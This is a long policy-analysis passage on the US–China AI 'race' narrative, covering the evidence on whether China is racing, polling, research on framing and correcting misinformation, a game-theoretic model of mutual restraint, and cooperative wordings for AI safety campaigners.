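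The speakers may still be sincere. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* finds that Amodei and Altman were already deeply convinced in their early writings that AI is a winner-take-all contest, before either had today's fortune to protect. The critics have backers too. Transformer's main funder, as Lu discloses, is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund the case for containing China. A speaker's interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't settle whether the claims are true.

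### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that the strong form of the race narrative is almost exclusively Western, and that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States.

Lu's evidence about China supports his argument. China's main plan for the technology, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state programme to build AGI would require. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger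 language models will lead to AGI and expect it to need a body. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also took part in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), says Chinese developers are racing in efficiency, adoption and robotics instead.

The spending gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese companies may be spending less because they cannot buy advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem and that bans on these chips were. If so, the gap is a poor guide to what Chinese companies would do without the controls. Official documents can also change. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious but more than the AI+ Initiative contains.

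Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "race". In one, competitors are trying to reach AGI, and the first to do so gains a lasting advantage. In the other, countries compete for customers, influence and military strength, as they do in many industries. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* observes that nobody bases American car policy on beating China in a car race, and that AI is different only if one accepts some unusual assumptions, such as a sudden explosion of technological progress. Some officials talk about a race without making those assumptions. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. China is clearly competing in that sense, but there is much less evidence that its government is trying to reach AGI first.

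### The case for taking the race seriously

In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel argues that the contest is already under way and that America has no better option than to win it. He thinks both countries see AI as potentially decisive in war. China has also built AI tools for surveillance and control, and it exports them. Drexel agrees that the dangers call for cooperation between the superpowers, but he expects very little of it from Beijing. He reasons that a large American lead would be safer than a small one, because if the two countries were nearly equal and one would not cooperate, each would abandon its standards to get ahead.

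Drexel also regards China's poor safety culture as probably the largest source of catastrophic risk from AI. If he is right, getting other countries to use American systems may prevent more accidents than a treaty would. He thinks American officials talk too much abroad about existential risk. Many developing countries suspect that safety rules would be used to hold them back, and China encourages the suspicion. But he would continue diplomacy on keeping AI in nuclear command systems under responsible control.

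Others defend parts of this case. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and the former congressman Will Hurd argued that chip controls can give America a real advantage, because Chinese developers have to use twice the computing power for the same results. In Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI, when governments don't know how close their rivals are and may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. Critics of the race narrative also accept parts of the case. An essay from the AI Now Institute calls concern about Chinese surveillance and repression urgent.

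Drexel argues persuasively that the rivalry exists, and a campaigner who denies it will lose credibility with people who follow Chinese policy. His conclusion is less secure, because a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses the extra time for caution. Amodei proposes to do so, but Trump treated caution as a threat to the lead, and a country that reasons this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

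Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether giving up safety rules would help win it. He calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects each benefit its supporters promise. They expect a durable lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. They expect faster innovation, but he says clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. They also expect greater security, but he says unregulated models would help a country's enemies spread disinformation and build biological weapons.

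The first two replies can be challenged. A gap between models' scores may not reliably indicate military advantage, and even a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to speed up its own development. Abiri's support for regulation also relies partly on an analogy with environmental standards for cars. But his point about biological weapons holds whichever country is ahead, since terrorists could misuse an American model as easily as a Chinese one. This gives campaigners an argument for safety testing that people who believe in the race can accept.

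### How the story can make itself true

Suppose an American president announces a race for global dominance. Officials in Beijing can't know his intentions, so they treat his words as evidence. The cautious ones plan for the possibility that he means it, and ask for more computing power and fewer restrictions on Chinese companies. American officials see the resulting programme, can't be sure of its purpose either, and cite it as proof that China is racing. Both countries are now less safe, though each government was only trying to protect itself. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

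Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays that Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) published in June, has a similar theme, that the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the collection, considers competition between nations over AI inevitable but argues that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves fewer opportunities for collaboration. In another essay, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as firmly as real strategic need.

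Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant remarked that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Their opponents could now use the same argument that Andreessen Horowitz had used in California. This single remark doesn't show that any Chinese rule was weakened or dropped.

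China responded publicly to the Action Plan by issuing one of its own, which is harder to fit into the theory. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Hine reads China's plan as a challenge to the United States to take part in global AI governance or look obstructionist. Beijing evidently saw more to gain from appearing cooperative than from declaring a race, whatever its private plans. By the spring of 2026, the two governments were also considering official talks on AI.

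Actions probably matter more than words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation each lead to more of the other. A Chinese official who has watched the United States cut off the supply of advanced chips since 2022 can conclude from that alone that it wants to hold China back. Milder language could help Chinese advocates of safety rules in their domestic debates, but by itself it is unlikely to change how the two governments see each other.

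### Racial language in the race narrative

McInerney argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* that the rhetoric of an AI arms race is racialised. It presents China and the United States as opposed civilisations, which makes peaceful alternatives hard to imagine. It also revives the "Yellow Peril", an old fear among Europeans and Americans that Asian people would overrun or control them, and attaches it to technology. She recommends ways for policymakers and journalists to avoid such language.

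This is an interpretation of texts, and it doesn't measure whether the rhetoric makes audiences more hostile to Chinese people. It also doesn't imply that every criticism of China is racist. The claim that the Chinese government uses AI to watch its citizens, for example, is about a government's actions, and readers can check it. Drexel comes closer to the language McInerney describes when he infers "fundamental differences in moral visions" from China's record on genetic research. Speakers can avoid most of the problem by naming the specific ministry, company or policy, which is also more accurate because Chinese scientists, companies and officials disagree with one another about AI.

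### How far the public accepts the race narrative

Polls on the race seem to contradict one another. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found "a resounding yes" on whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest that America must win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most voters would accept the risk of losing the lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that fewer than half of adults thought it very important for the United States to lead.

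| Survey | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | Importance of American leadership in AI, from 0 to 10 | 37 per cent gave it 10; 72 per cent gave it 6 or more |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Whether they wanted stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China | A majority chose stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Importance of American leadership in AI, in words | 43 per cent said extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat, 22 per cent not too or not at all |

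RAND and Pew differ mainly in which answers they emphasise. RAND's 72 per cent includes everyone above the middle of the scale. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" answers brings its total to 77 per cent. At the top of the scale, about 44 per cent of RAND's respondents gave a 9 or a 10, close to the 43 per cent of Pew's who answered "very important". The comparison is rough, because nobody knows which number a person who says "very important" would pick, and the surveys were a year apart. But the results give no reason to think that the two surveys found different public opinion.

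RAND and Pew asked whether people wanted the lead without mentioning a trade-off, while Swartz's polling firm, Change Research, made them choose between the lead and stricter rules. The same person can want both and still give up the lead when forced to choose. Change Research found this in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, and a majority also wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question included the possible loss of the lead.

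How the question described the downside of stricter rules probably matters a great deal. Respondents read that these rules could *potentially* mean ceding the lead in AI, which is much milder than what believers in the race expect. Someone like McGuire would ask whether voters wanted stricter rules even if China gained a decisive military advantage, and fewer would probably say yes. Campaigners can cite the result against politicians who say voters care more about leading in AI than about safety, but it doesn't show that voters would accept Chinese dominance.

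RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. It infers that this worry comes from views of China in general. If so, information about AI will do little to reduce it, and campaigners may do better to argue about the purpose of leading in AI than to try to change people's opinion of China.

None of these questions tests the whole race narrative, because none covers whether the winner would gain lasting dominance. Trump says that America leads in AI and must protect its position, but only 12 per cent of Pew's respondents thought that the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 per cent thought that China was ahead and a third weren't sure. Pew did not ask whether those who put China ahead wanted America to speed up.

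## When to speak: the case for framing early

The race narrative was part of official American strategy by 2021, four years before AI safety campaigners turned to the general public. People who think the narrative is harmful may wonder whether campaigning earlier could have kept it from taking hold. They now face the same decision about whether to speak early on subjects that are still unfamiliar to most people, such as AI systems that help build their successors.

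The argument for speaking early goes as follows:

1. When a subject is new, most people have weak views about it or none.
2. The first frame they meet organises what they learn later.
3. Corrections only partly undo false beliefs.
4. Preventing a harmful meme therefore costs less than removing it.

### Baum's case for prevention

The main statement of this argument as applied to AI is *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) by Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. The paper uses research on climate change, vaccines and health policy to compare ways of preventing false beliefs with ways of correcting them.

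| Aim | Measure | Baum's example | Baum's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Educate prominent voices | Climate briefings for television weather forecasters | Such people are busy, and some already hold the false belief |
| Prevent | Damage the reputation of those who mislead | Letters warning state legislators about fact-checkers | Criticism can sour relations, and professional contrarians enjoy it |
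| Prevent | Mobilise against institutions that mislead | Google employees' protest against a military AI project | Staff can change even profitable practices |
| Prevent | Point journalists to questions that are really open | Debating carbon taxes instead of whether the planet is warming | This still gives journalists two sides to report |
| Prevent | Pass or enforce laws | The American judgment against tobacco companies | The case took ten years, and few claims about superintelligence can be proved |
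| Correct | Build expert consensus and publicise it | Messages about agreement among climate scientists | AI experts still disagree about a great deal |
| Correct | Address people's motives for believing | Affirming people's self-worth before giving them unwelcome facts | Superintelligence may threaten people's sense of their own worth |
| Correct | Inoculate | Telling people about a false vaccine rumour before they hear it | This works better than giving the correct facts alone |
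| Correct | Explain in detail what is wrong and why | Classroom texts that refute misconceptions | The audience has to pay attention |

Baum prefers prevention to correction, but the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers can test a correction in a laboratory, whereas prevention depends on institutions and circumstances. In a summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he admits that he had to be "a bit more creative" about prevention. His best evidence is a field experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, who sent randomly chosen state legislators letters about the harm a fact-checker could do to their reputations. Those legislators then made fewer false statements than the others. This suggests that politicians respond to the threat of exposure, but Nyhan and Reifler did not compare early messages with late ones.

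Prevention can cost more than correction because a campaign also spends money on memes that would never have spread. Suppose preventing one meme costs P, correcting it later costs C, and a share q of the memes a campaign prepares for would have spread without prevention. If both methods work equally well, prevention is cheaper only when P < qC. If one meme in ten would have spread, preventing each has to cost less than a tenth of what correcting it would. Campaigners are poor at guessing which phrases will catch on, so q may be small. Prevention can still be worth the money if corrections usually fail.

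Misinformation is also different from a frame. Baum's clearest example of misinformation is the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2018 statement that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. Baum cites a survey that found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university, Harvard. Anyone can check a claim like that. The race narrative is harder to refute, because the United States and China really are rivals and people disagree about how much weight to give the rivalry. Research on correcting falsehoods therefore applies more to particular claims within the narrative, such as the claim that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", than to the narrative as a whole.

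### Whether the first frame lasts

People can have opinions about a subject they know almost nothing about. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a survey of some 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. About 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, but 90 per cent gave an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Many of these opinions were probably weak. Kahan and Rejeski attribute them to quick emotional reactions, so even the first campaigner to frame an issue has to deal with an audience's existing feelings about business, government and technology.

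AI as a whole is no longer new in this sense, because by 2025 Americans were hearing more about it than about healthcare costs. The argument for speaking early now applies mainly to narrower questions, such as how long a company should wait before it lets a new model help build the next one.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman tested how the order of messages affects opinion. In one of their two experiments, participants read arguments about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law. Some stressed protection from terrorism and others stressed civil liberties. Some participants got the opposing messages together, and others got them at different times. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

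But the first message influenced some people more than later ones did. Chong and Druckman asked part of their sample to judge, as they read, how much each argument changed their support for the law. These participants formed an opinion at once, kept it, and gave more weight to what they had read first. Participants who hadn't done this formed an opinion later from what they remembered, which was mostly the latest message.

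This suggests different timing for different audiences. Legislative staff, specialist journalists and researchers evaluate arguments as part of their jobs, so the first frame is probably more likely to last with them. Most voters pay less attention to AI policy, and a message shortly before they vote is likely to influence them more than one a year earlier. However, Chong and Druckman produced the difference through instructions to participants and did not compare legislative staff with voters.

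Repeating a message may not make its effect last either. In a separate experiment with 1,324 people, repeated exposure to a frame didn't systematically strengthen its effect on their opinions.

Frames may fade within weeks, but the race narrative has lasted for years, probably in part because it doesn't depend on people remembering it. Officials wrote it into strategies and export controls, companies won contracts by invoking it, and both had reasons to keep repeating it. An early speaker who wants a frame to last should therefore try to get it into laws, job descriptions and budgets as well as persuade people.

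### How well corrections and advance warnings work

The evidence that corrections often fail is better than the evidence that first frames last. In the early experiments that Baum describes, people read a story in which volatile chemicals caused a fire, and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. When asked, they said that the chemicals weren't there, but they still named them as the cause when they explained the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence of misinformation. Baum's explanation, taken from Ecker and colleagues, is that memory has to be stable as well as flexible, so people rarely erase an outdated belief and only gradually lose access to it.

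Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) reported that explicitly warning people about the continued influence of misinformation reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it, and usually explaining what is wrong with it. Baum lists it as a form of correction, but it works in advance, so it supports the case for speaking early. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested it on 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. Reading that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised participants' estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. When they also read a misleading petition that denied the consensus, the gain disappeared. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third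 of the gain, and a detailed warning about the petition preserved about two-thirds.

Campaigners for AI safety could use the same method before a legislature debates a testing bill. They could tell legislators that opponents will probably say the bill hands the lead to China, as opponents of California's SB 1047 did, and then explain how long the tests would take and which companies would have to run them. But the climate experiment relied on a scientific consensus that AI researchers don't have, and on a petition that was plainly misleading. People can also use inoculation against true arguments. If the tests would delay American companies by a year, warning legislators to expect scaremongering would leave them worse informed.

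### Nanotechnology and the limits of information

Speaking early also won't bring people together simply by giving them accurate information. Surveys in the 2000s found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, and some researchers inferred that others would too as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this in December 2006 with 1,862 people from an online panel (*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, 2008).

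About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and a paragraph on risks, such as harm to people who breathe the particles in. Everyone then said whether the risks outweighed the benefits. The researchers had also measured how much participants favoured individual freedom over collective needs, and hierarchy over equality.

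The information didn't make people more favourable overall. Compared with people who had read only the definition, those who valued markets and hierarchy saw more benefit, and those who valued equality and community saw more risk. Kahan and colleagues concluded that familiarity didn't cause the favourable views in the earlier surveys, and that people with pro-technology values were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it.

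The group that got the information was small, averaging fewer than 90 people for each of the four combinations of values the researchers used, so the size of the split is uncertain. But two later experiments by the same team also found that values affected how people interpreted information.

In one experiment, people tended to adopt the position of whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values, but groups moved closer together when experts with familiar values appeared on both sides. In the other, the researchers emphasised different uses of nanotechnology. Emphasising consumer goods made nanotechnology seem safer to people who valued commerce and riskier to people who valued equality and community, while emphasising pollution monitoring had the opposite effect. Messages that presented nanotechnology as protection against frightening things, such as arsenic in groundwater or biological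 weapons, made people think it was riskier. The researchers also tried to appeal to everyone by emphasising businesses that would clean up the environment, but this didn't work.

These results suggest that the first frame for AI may matter most because of the political side it seems to belong to. Baum advised keeping AI away from polarising ideologies and pointed out that members of both parties had sponsored early AI bills in Congress. Avoiding polarisation is a more modest goal than getting a favourite message in first, and it may be more achievable. Kahan and Rejeski called the effects of different framings large but mostly unpredictable, so anyone who speaks early about an unfamiliar technology should test the message on people with different values before spreading it.

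### The case against speaking early

People who hear that a technology will be enormously powerful may decide to build it. Critics often say that warnings about superintelligence helped inspire the companies now developing AI.

Sam Altman has supported this claim. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. An email Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence because he wrote it before OpenAI existed. In it he said that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

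Both statements have weaknesses as evidence. Altman posted the first one years later and may have been teasing a critic. He wrote the second to a rich potential backer who had publicly called AI dangerous, so he had reason to appeal to that fear. Still, the two statements together make it likely that the warnings influenced the founding of OpenAI. It's much less clear that AI would have developed more slowly without the warnings. Google had already bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, and other investors could see the commercial value of AI without being warned about extinction.

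According to Noahpinion, the companies also keep building AI because they believe somebody else would build it anyway, but their reasons for continuing may differ from their reasons for starting.

The early warnings reached a small circle that included people with the money and skill to build AI. Some of them accepted that AI would be powerful but not that anyone could stop it. A public warning in 2026 carries less of this risk, because the companies already exist. The risk is greater with governments that haven't yet committed themselves. Palladium argues that if Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they would have reason either to catch up or to halt everyone's progress, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Speakers can reduce the risk by saying less about the advantage AI would give its owner and more about the difficulty of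 controlling it.

A warning can also come so early that it damages the speaker's credibility. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, whom Baum quotes, complained in 2018 that large claims about AI bring publicity, investment and regulation, followed by disappointment and a collapse in funding. Baum suspects that Bentley wanted to protect his field, and investment has since grown enormously. But the worry is reasonable when a warning includes a date. A campaigner who says that AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years will have to explain why she was wrong if that doesn't happen.

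Recent experience gives little sign that early warnings used up the public's patience. Noahpinion lists the researchers who left AI companies over safety before Jacob Coxon did, starting with Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023. Coxon's departure attracted far more attention than any of theirs, but it should have attracted less if people had tired of such warnings. The earlier warnings may have prepared journalists to take him seriously, or they may have made no difference.

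Early frames can also disappear because the people who introduced them, however prominent, find another message more useful. According to Palladium, the leading AI companies first described AI as something that would benefit all of humanity, with risks they would manage along the way. By 2024 they were increasingly presenting it as a contest between nations. In Palladium's view, they did so because rivalry with China was almost the only theme that could win support from both American parties for public investment.

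### When a frame has already settled

Campaigners who arrive late can prepare for an event that makes people reconsider. Noah Smith isn't sure why Coxon's resignation drew so much attention, but he suggests that the Hugging Face break-in, a breakthrough in mathematics or the visible improvement of AI may have made people receptive. If even a close observer can't tell afterwards which event mattered, campaigners are unlikely to predict the next one. But they can prepare for several kinds, such as an attack by AI agents, a sudden wave of layoffs or an accident in a hospital, and have a short explanation, a speaker and a specific proposal ready for each. Chong and Druckman's finding that most people give extra weight to what they heard last makes this approach more promising.

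The event should be relevant to the proposal. After a break-in by AI agents, a campaigner can reasonably ask for independent tests of whether companies can contain their systems. If she uses the same break-in to demand a ban on chatbots for children, listeners may suspect that she would have used any event to make that demand.

Baum advises against messages of the form "X is false", because people may remember X and forget that it was false. He relied on studies of a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, later concluded that such effects are rare, and that a speaker can safely mention a false claim once, after stating the fact and before explaining the error. Dwelling on a rival's frame still takes time away from the speaker's own. If a senator spends her two minutes on television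 insisting that America is not in a race with China, she keeps the discussion on the race and has no time left to offer another frame.

She would do better to offer another explanation for what people have noticed. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) found that readers relied less on a discredited cause of a fire when they learned of a different cause, such as arson. When the correction gave no other cause, readers filled the gap in the story with what they had heard before.

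People who believe the race narrative have noticed that companies are spending vast sums and releasing new models every few months. The senator could say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are hurrying because each fears losing customers and investors to the others, and that a common testing rule would let all of them take more care. This explains the haste without mentioning China. Someone who worries about Chinese military AI will need a separate answer, because competition for customers doesn't explain what the Chinese army is doing.

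How much detail a campaigner should give depends on how long people will listen. A meta-analysis that Baum cites found that texts explaining both the error and the correct account were the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions about science. A campaigner can use this approach in a long article or a briefing for legislators. In a television interview, she may have time for only one sentence and should use it for her own explanation.

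## Describing AI development in cooperative terms

A campaigner who stops arguing about the race narrative could instead use a *cooperative frame*, which presents AI development as a shared problem in which the parties gain from mutual restraint or joint work. This frame is hard to make convincing because many listeners expect a rival to exploit any restraint. A simple game shows what these listeners would have to believe for restraint to make sense to them.

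### A game between two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint. Restraint here means making a system safe before building a stronger one. The developers may be companies or countries, and neither knows what the other will choose. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B shows restraint | B races |
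|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. If B shows restraint, A gets a payoff of 3 for restraint and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by showing restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Appeals to trust don't help here, because even a developer who is certain of the other's restraint does better by racing.

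Now suppose the lone racer may lose control of what it builds, and this danger cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. Let q be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. A's expected payoff is 3q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when 3q is greater than 1 + q, or when q is above one half. Each developer now wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on what they expect of each other.

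Subtracting 2 from both developers' payoffs whenever either races gives the same threshold as reducing only the lone racer's payoff, even though an AI out of control would also harm the developer that held back. If B races, A is exposed to the danger whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect which choice is better for A.

Verification lowers the threshold. If inspectors can tell A early that B is racing, A can respond before it falls far behind. If this raises the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 0.5, A can expect 3q + 0.5(1 − q), or 0.5 + 2.5q, from restraint. This is more than the 1 + q it can expect from racing when q is above one third. A developer that thinks the other has a 40 per cent chance of showing restraint would therefore race without verification and hold back with it.

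A cooperative message therefore has to show that the winner of a race could also lose, and it has to make reciprocity believable. The first is harder with people who accept the race narrative, because they value winning at far more than 4. If lasting dominance is worth 10 to them and the danger subtracts 2, racing is still worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues question whether the winner would keep that dominance. They argue that if a country used superintelligence to gain dominance and then lost control of it, the superintelligence might end up at the top of the hierarchy instead.

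Words can't replace verification. A good speaker might raise A's estimate of q from 40 to 60 per cent without changing B's intentions. If B then races, A gets 0, and people will remember that the speaker told them to trust B.

### What experiments show about cooperative language

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American students play a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but the researchers called it the "Community Game" for some players and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Players cooperated much more often in the Community Game, starting with the first round. People who knew the players had expected the name to matter far less than it did, and the players' reputations did not predict who would cooperate. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots, had a similar result.

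Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects*, investigated why names have this effect. They too found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when the players moved one after the other. They concluded that a name changes what people expect of each other (q in the game above) rather than how much they want to cooperate.

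This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to replace talk of a race, but the players were students in a laboratory, with little at stake and no voters or generals to answer to. Governments have spies and satellites, and will probably trust that intelligence more than a friendly name. If Ellingsen and colleagues are right, language should matter most where neither side can see what the other is doing, and less as verification improves.

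Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested messages about AI itself on Americans. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
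- The article on the risks of a race said that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning about war, and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI even at the risk of a worse arms race, and with working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Most of the messages made little difference. Only the article with Musk's quotation had a clear effect. It lowered support for military investment but did not clearly raise support for cooperation.

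Zhang and Dafoe report a "27%" fall in support but do not explain in their text what the percentage measures. If half of the people who read no article agreed with the investment, a relative fall of 27 per cent would leave 36.5 per cent agreeing, and a fall of 27 percentage points would leave 23 per cent. The number could also be a change of 0.27 points in the average answer. On a five-point scale, that would be about 7 per cent of the scale's width, which is closer to the effects of other short messages about AI. Campaigners can safely cite the direction of the effect but not its size.

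The experiment is also weak evidence against appeals to common humanity. The two articles about war quoted different people, so participants may have been reacting to Musk and Hawking. One article had a statistically significant effect and the other did not, but that does not establish that the first worked better. All the participants had just read about an arms race, so the experiment only shows how people respond to a cooperative message after a race message, though that is the usual situation in Washington.

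Its most useful finding may be that people didn't see the two policies as alternatives. They weakly agreed with both, and their answers about one were almost uncorrelated with their answers about the other (−0.05). Persuading people that America should cooperate with China may therefore not change their minds about military spending. Zhang and Dafoe recommend explaining the trade-off, for example by saying that more military AI makes cooperation less likely.

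Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied which policies people prefer, rather than how to word them. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked at either the national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

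Across the seven countries, proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. International proposals beat national ones by only about 3 points. In the two countries that matter most for an AI race, Chinese participants preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or policing.

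This suggests that an American campaigner should lead with safety and present an agreement with China as a way to get it. The word "international" probably won't win over or put off many voters. Military AI looks like the best subject for a joint rule. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not tell participants that an international rule might cause their country to lose its lead, or that a rival might break the rule, and opponents of any real proposal would say both.

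### Five cooperative wordings

Speakers who want to describe AI development in cooperative terms have several wordings to choose from.

| Wording | Sample sentence | What listeners have to accept | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | "An AI that nobody controls would threaten both countries." | The winner of a race could lose too | Gives no reason to expect restraint from the rival |
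| Common humanity | "AI should serve all of humanity." | People in other countries matter as much as their own | Says nothing about incentives |
| Joint scientific project | "Our scientists should work together to make AI safe." | Both sides gain from sharing research | Sharing may help the rival catch up |
| Arms control between rivals | "Rivals can agree on limits that each can check." | Enemies can keep a bargain | Presents AI as a weapon, and depends on verification |
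| Pacing | "AI should advance no faster than our ability to make it safe." | Somebody can control the speed | Leaves open how slow is slow enough |

Talking about shared danger accomplishes the first of the two tasks and has the best experimental support, although that support comes from one article about war. American officials have also used this approach. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China before talks in September. Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, recommends something similar in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, arguing that countries may find it easier to agree on what they all could lose than on what each could gain.

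Appeals to common humanity suit people who already think in those terms. Lundgren and Tallberg found that participants who favoured solving global problems together, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, more strongly preferred international rules on AI. Such an appeal is likely to confirm an American security official's suspicion that the speaker has not thought about China.

CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together, is the usual model for a joint scientific project. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, discusses a "CERN for AI". He means it mainly for middle powers that can't afford their own frontier models, since the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A joint laboratory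 would be much harder for the United States and China, because research that makes a model safer can also make it more useful. They would avoid some of this problem if they only compared testing methods.

Describing an AI agreement as arms control acknowledges the rivalry between countries from the start. Fortune (2026) describes experts who favour a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and mutual constraint, as an answer to the fear that a pause would hand China the lead. People can support such a deal while still distrusting China. But the comparison may encourage officials to think of AI as a weapon their country must have, and AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles.

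Miailhe offers the protection of the ozone layer as another precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 gave countries only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Researchers announced the ozone hole seven weeks later, and within about two years countries had agreed on the binding Montreal Protocol. The precedent supports starting with modest steps, but nobody expected leadership in refrigerants to bring lasting dominance, so governments had less to fear from restraint than they do with AI.

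"Pacing" is the newest of the five terms and became prominent in 2026. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss it in their September talks. The word sounds milder than "pause" or "ban", and people who disagree about how much to slow down can all use it. That helps build a coalition, but a legislator who hears that people support pacing learns little about what they want. Despite the milder word, President Trump treated the proposal as a demand to apply the brakes.

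A speaker addressing sceptics of cooperation would do best to combine shared danger, as the reason for restraint, with arms control, as the reason to think restraint could last. This is a judgement based on the game and on thin evidence, because none of these experiments compared all five wordings. Joint research and pacing fit better in the part of a message about what to do next.

### Amodei's plan and his language about China

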